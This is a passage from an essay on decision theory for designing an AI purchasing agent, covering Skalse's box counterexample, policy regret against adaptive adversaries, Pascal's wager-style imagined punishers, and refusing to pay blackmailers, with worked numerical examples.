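*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simpler version that works against any theory. The agent can take one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

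| What the theory permits | Opaque box contains | A follower gets | Another agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

So no theory can guarantee that its followers always do at least as well as everyone else.

Skalse considers three replies. One is that the problem is unfair, but it is hard to say why. The organizer needs to know only what the theory permits, not anything about the person choosing, and everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. Another is that the two agents face different problems, because agents who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so the two have different beliefs about what they will do. But this reply would also rule out some of the usual comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

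The remaining reply is that a theory can be right to permit taking only the transparent box, even though other agents do better, because the opaque box would be empty if the theory permitted taking it. Skalse worries that the rational choice would then depend on which theory an agent already follows. This seems less of a problem for a designer, who has to pick one policy and accept how others respond to it. A policy that earns $1,000 is better than one that earns nothing, even if an agent with a different policy would have found $2,000.

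Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar difficulty in a footnote. If an agent follows their decision theory and someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of it, that agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may not. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this intuitively unfair, but they have no general way to turn it into an equivalent problem for a different theory.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) also think it is unrealistic to expect any theory to earn the most in every situation. They worry more about theories whose followers lose money when they could have declined to take part. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. She is right 75% of the time, so the box the buyer takes contains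 money 25% of the time. Buying therefore loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

A follower of causal decision theory buys anyway. It knows that the seller can't have predicted that it would take both boxes, so it thinks at least one has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. It treats that chance as independent of its choice, so it expects to gain at least $0.50.

Sellers would profit from setting up this situation, but nobody obviously profits from setting up Skalse's boxes. So a designer should worry more about observers that could make money from a weakness in the agent's policy than about those that would lose by punishing it.

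### Penalties for conduct elsewhere

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness is poorly suited to cases where an agent is treated according to how it treated third parties. If a supplier denies the purchasing agent a rush order because the agent refused to pay someone else early, the penalty depends on the agent's behavior in a different problem. Their definition therefore classes the problem as unfair, along with nearly every case of indirect reciprocity.

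The reference page *fair problem class* uses a broader definition, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's "choices and policies" but not directly on its algorithm. The two definitions give different results for some of the observers the purchasing agent might meet.

| What the observer penalizes | Fair if only behavior in this problem counts | Fair if all choices and policies count |
|---|---|---|
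| Paying the observer itself late | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to pay another supplier early | No | Yes |
| Paying another supplier early | No | Yes |
| Refusing early payment, but only if the motive was greed | No | No |
| Using a particular AI model, whatever the agent does | No | No |

The designer could also keep the narrower definition and treat all the agent's dealings as one long problem. This has the same effect as the broader definition, because everything the agent has done then counts as behavior in the current problem.

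Either way, the designer can't use fairness to decide which observers to take seriously. The broader definition allows both a supplier that rewards early payment and an eccentric customer that punishes it. It excludes observers that ask about motives, but a supplier can have good reason to ask why the agent refused to pay early, just as Martin and Cushman's players had good reason to consider intentions when choosing partners.

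Fairness is useful for comparing decision theories, because a theory shouldn't be judged worse for a penalty that no choice could have avoided. The designer instead needs to know how likely each observer is and how much harm it could do.

### An observer that never forgets the first move

An agent that doesn't know what its observers want can try different things and keep whatever works, but this kind of learning fails against some observers. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) prove this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*.

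In their model, an agent chooses an action in each of T rounds and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An adversary decides in advance how each loss will depend on everything the agent has done so far. Let Xₜ be the agent's action in round t and fₜ the rule that sets the loss in that round. Policy regret compares the agent's expected total loss with what it would have lost by always playing the best single action y, counting how the adversary would have reacted to that:

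E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The usual measure, which theorists call regret, replaces only the latest action with y and leaves the agent's earlier actions unchanged. The difference matters when observers remember past actions. Suppose every supplier stops serving the purchasing agent for good after one late payment. Nothing the agent does afterwards can help, so its ordinary regret stops growing, even though it has ruined itself. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep ordinary regret low by finding an action that makes every alternative look equally bad.

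To prove their theorem, they construct an adversary that cares only about the agent's first move. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 rounds. The agent must choose one of the two with a probability p of at least one-half in the first round. The adversary picks that action as the one to punish. The first round costs nothing, and every later round costs 1 if the agent opened with the forbidden action and 0 if it didn't. The expected loss is

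p(T − 1) ≥ 0.5 × 999 = 499.5

Always playing the other action would have lost nothing, so the agent's policy regret is at least 499.5, and it is 999 if the agent's first move is completely predictable. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent's average performance never catches up with that of the best fixed action. The penalty first arrives in the second round, when it is already too late for the agent to change anything.

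Like Skalse's organizer, this adversary needs to know how the agent makes decisions. Arora and colleagues describe another adversary that copies the calculations of EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, and sets the loss from each action equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. EXP3 drifts toward choosing all actions equally often, so with two actions it eventually loses about one-half per round. An agent that always chose the same action would lose much less.

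The theorem shows that for any agent there is an adversary that can do this, but not that the agent is likely to meet one. If the designer thinks a supplier is more likely to hold a grudge over a late first payment than over an early one, the agent should make its first payment early. Learning can't replace that judgment, which may well be right.

### Observers that forget

Learning becomes possible again if observers have limited memory. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary learning algorithm by making it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The first m rounds of the block may reflect what the agent did before. After that, observers respond only to the new action, so the agent can see what it would get by sticking to it. If suppliers remember the last 5 orders and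 the agent tries each payment policy for 50 orders, at most a tenth of each block is misleading.

For an ordinary algorithm whose regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the adapted version has policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the damage from old memories but leave fewer blocks to learn from. Choosing the best length for EXP3 with k actions gives a bound of

(m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

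plus smaller terms. With two actions and observers that remember one earlier action, the main term is about 427 for 1,000 rounds and 42,700 for a million. That is 0.43 a round in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The guarantee is weak at first, but it keeps improving, whereas an agent facing the grudge-holder never catches up.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that other researchers have since proved a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on T^(2/3) in general. The paper also shows that an agent sometimes cannot have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. In its example, an agent that took the same action in the previous two rounds gets 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its previous two actions differed, it gets 0.

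An agent that never switches gets one-half every round, and no other fixed action does better. But its ordinary regret is high, because in any round it could have got 1 by switching. A purchasing agent with a good reputation faces much the same temptation, since it could always gain today by refusing a supplier that trusts it. Training it to minimize ordinary regret might teach it to sacrifice its reputation for short-term gains. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues think such conflicts are less likely when the other party is pursuing its own interests instead of trying to cause regret. They prove that two players can keep both kinds of regret low if both use algorithms that don't overreact to recent events.

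*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's regret against policies that respond to what others do. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Players who both use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, get 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret but low regret by the new measure.

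Liu and colleagues prove that learning in this setting requires opponents with imperfect memories, and that a fixed limit on memory isn't enough, because an opponent can use its own recent actions to remember older events. Suppose a supplier helps a buyer only if both of them helped last time. The supplier remembers only one round, but after one refusal by either side it never helps again, because each of its refusals causes the next.

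Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the influence of past events fades exponentially as newer ones accumulate. A supplier that would help after some histories must then have at least a small chance of helping after every other one. So an agent can learn from its mistakes only if the people it offends sometimes give it another chance.

Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, use a stricter benchmark and compare the agent with the best possible sequence of actions, including sequences that keep changing. Assuming that the observer has limited memory is not enough here, because it could reward only one secret sequence. If that sequence has 20 steps with two options each, the agent has about a million possibilities to search. But if the observer only counts how often the agent took the same action in the last m rounds, they show that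 regret with K actions over T rounds is at most about mK√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. A supplier that looks only at how many of a buyer's last ten payments were early would be this kind of observer.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) also gets regret that grows with √T, in games the agent can only partly observe. It assumes that how the opponent responds to the agent's policy doesn't change over time, and that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the response. The result also extends to opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so learning can be much faster when opponents respond predictably.

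These results show that short memories can help an agent recover after it breaks an unknown rule. However, Bhaskar found that they can also destroy cooperation between generations, because nobody can tell who deserves a reward. A designer who can't find out in advance what observers want should prefer markets where old records count for less, and should be most careful with acts that nobody will forget.

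### Weighing real and imagined observers

Learning doesn't help with an observer that may never appear or that will respond only once. The designer can still estimate how likely and how severe each penalty would be, as with audiences that are known to disagree.

Suppose the agent could either favor its client by squeezing suppliers wherever their contracts allow, which gains 4, or treat suppliers fairly, which gains nothing directly. The designer thinks suppliers are 90% likely to penalize squeezing by 10, and the client is 30% likely to penalize fairness by 10.

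| Policy | Direct gain | Expected penalty | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the client | 4 | 9 | −5 | −6 |
| Treat suppliers fairly | 0 | 3 | −3 | −10 |

Fairness is better by 2, so imagined observers change the decision only if their expected penalties for fairness are more than 2 higher than their expected penalties for favoring the client.

For example, if there is a 1% chance that a customer exists who would impose a penalty of 100 for fairness, the total for fairness falls from −3 to −4, which is still better than the −5 for favoring the client. At 3%, it falls to −6, and favoring the client looks better. But if a customer who would penalize favoring the client just as harshly is equally likely to exist, the total for favoring the client falls to −8, and fairness is again ahead by 2.

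The designer can make the decision less sensitive to such guesses by learning more about the real observers. If the client turned out to have only a 10% chance of objecting to fairness, the totals would be −5 and −1, and imagined observers would have to shift the difference between them by more than 4 to change the decision.

### When opposite punishers cancel

Pascal's wager raises the same problem. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God is unlikely to exist. He reasoned that believing requires little sacrifice and that, if God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, would then outweigh a finite sacrifice.

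According to the many-gods objection, Pascal left out other gods that might reward different people. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. There might even be a god that rewards honest doubters and punishes those who believe for the sake of a reward. Belief and disbelief would each have some chance of an infinite reward and some chance of an infinite punishment, so comparing their expected values would no longer show which is better.

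When the stakes are finite, opposite punishers cancel if their expected penalties are equal. Let a be the chance of meeting an observer that penalizes fairness by L, and b the chance of meeting one that penalizes squeezing by M. They cancel exactly if

aL = bM

A 1% chance of losing 100 cancels a 2% chance of losing 50. A designer who knows only that each observer is possible has no reason to think one more likely or more severe than the other, so it makes sense to treat them as canceling.

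Evidence can upset this balance. Defenders of Pascal's wager often reply that gods with long religious traditions are more probable than gods philosophers invented for the sake of argument. The purchasing agent's designer can argue similarly. All the assessment rules compared earlier, and nearly all the language models that Pires and colleagues tested, approve of helping a partner in good standing. An unknown observer is therefore probably more likely to penalize squeezing honest suppliers than treating them fairly, though their approval is only modest evidence about an observer unlike any of these rules or models.

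Very large penalties are harder to deal with. Suppose an imagined observer could impose a penalty of a million. The choice between the two policies would then change if the chance that it penalizes fairness exceeded the chance that it penalizes squeezing by more than two in a million. Nobody can estimate an unknown observer's wishes that precisely, so the choice would depend entirely on a guess, and anyone could influence the agent by describing a more terrible observer.

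The designer shouldn't ignore every small risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire is worth insuring against, because we know from past records how often fires happen and have no reason to think that buying insurance causes them. But the designer often has no idea which policy an imagined punisher would punish. A sensible rule is to ignore such a punisher, however large its penalty might be, unless there is some evidence about what it wants.

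### Ignoring observers that don't react to behavior

The designer could also count only observers that respond to what the agent does. This is usually harmless, because a penalty that is the same under every policy doesn't affect the comparison. If a customer dislikes the agent's AI model and will impose a penalty of 10 whatever the agent does, the totals become −15 and −13, and fairness is still better by 2.

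Gibbard and Harper (1978) illustrate this in *Death in Damascus*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the man and fleeing costs him $1,000. If Death predicts perfectly, the man will die wherever he goes, so he should stay in Damascus and save the $1,000.

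But the designer may be able to avoid a penalty that the agent can't. The designer chooses which model the agent runs on, so a customer's dislike of one model is a reason to consider another. The designer also writes the instructions that tell the agent what to aim for, so observers that care about motives are a reason to consider different instructions. This approach is therefore better suited to an agent choosing what to do than to a designer choosing what to build.

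### Preparing for the worst

Comparing policies only by their worst outcomes seems a poor way to choose, because it treats a 30% risk and a 90% risk the same. A cautious designer who used this rule in the example might favor the client, since the worst case for that policy is −6 and the worst case for fairness is −10.

Adding imagined observers makes the rule even less useful. If some possible observer could impose a penalty of 1,000 on either policy, in addition to the other penalties, the worst cases are −1,006 and −1,010, and the observers' likely reactions have no effect on the choice. If some possible observer could put the manufacturer out of business under any policy, every policy has the same worst case, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

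Caution works better when the designer applies it to estimates that might plausibly be wrong. Suppose the chance that suppliers penalize squeezing is between 70% and 95%, and the chance that the client penalizes fairness is between 20% and 40%. At the worst end of each range, favoring the client is worth 4 − 9.5 = −5.5 and fairness is worth −4, so fairness is both the more cautious choice and the one with the better expected value.

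### Refusing to reward threats

Some observers penalize an agent only because they hope it will give in. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000. She doesn't want to hurt herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

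Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay once the program is running, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she targets them. Yudkowsky and Soares's agents would refuse to pay even if they received the letter, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends them one.

Refusing can also be worthwhile if she makes mistakes. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly targeting a person who won't pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for always paying. If the chance is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so Yudkowsky and Soares's agents pay.

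The purchasing agent might face something similar if its rival threatens to disrupt a shipment unless the agent stops paying suppliers early. Suppose the agent loses 1 if it gives in and 10 if the shipment is disrupted. If the rival threatens every buyer it expects to give in, refusing is better as long as the rival threatens known refusers and follows through less than 10% of the time. But if the rival can't tell refusers from other buyers, it may threaten them all, and a refuser could lose 10 every time.

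The designer should not treat every penalty as a threat. A supplier that denies favors to stingy buyers gives them a reason to behave better, as a threat would, but it saves 1 by refusing and would refuse even if the buyers never changed. If the purchasing agent ignored this penalty on principle, it would keep losing favors. The designer should therefore ask whether the observer would still impose the penalty if the observer were certain the agent wouldn't give in. Communities that enforce a harmful rule would often still punish offenders in that case, because each member expects the others to punish them for letting an offender off.

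The case for refusing is stronger when the observer exists only in the designer's imagination. If an agent is known to ignore threats nobody has made, an observer that punishes in order to be obeyed has no reason to punish it. An observer that punishes out of conviction would do so anyway, so the designer should include it in the calculation like any other, weighted by the evidence that it exists.
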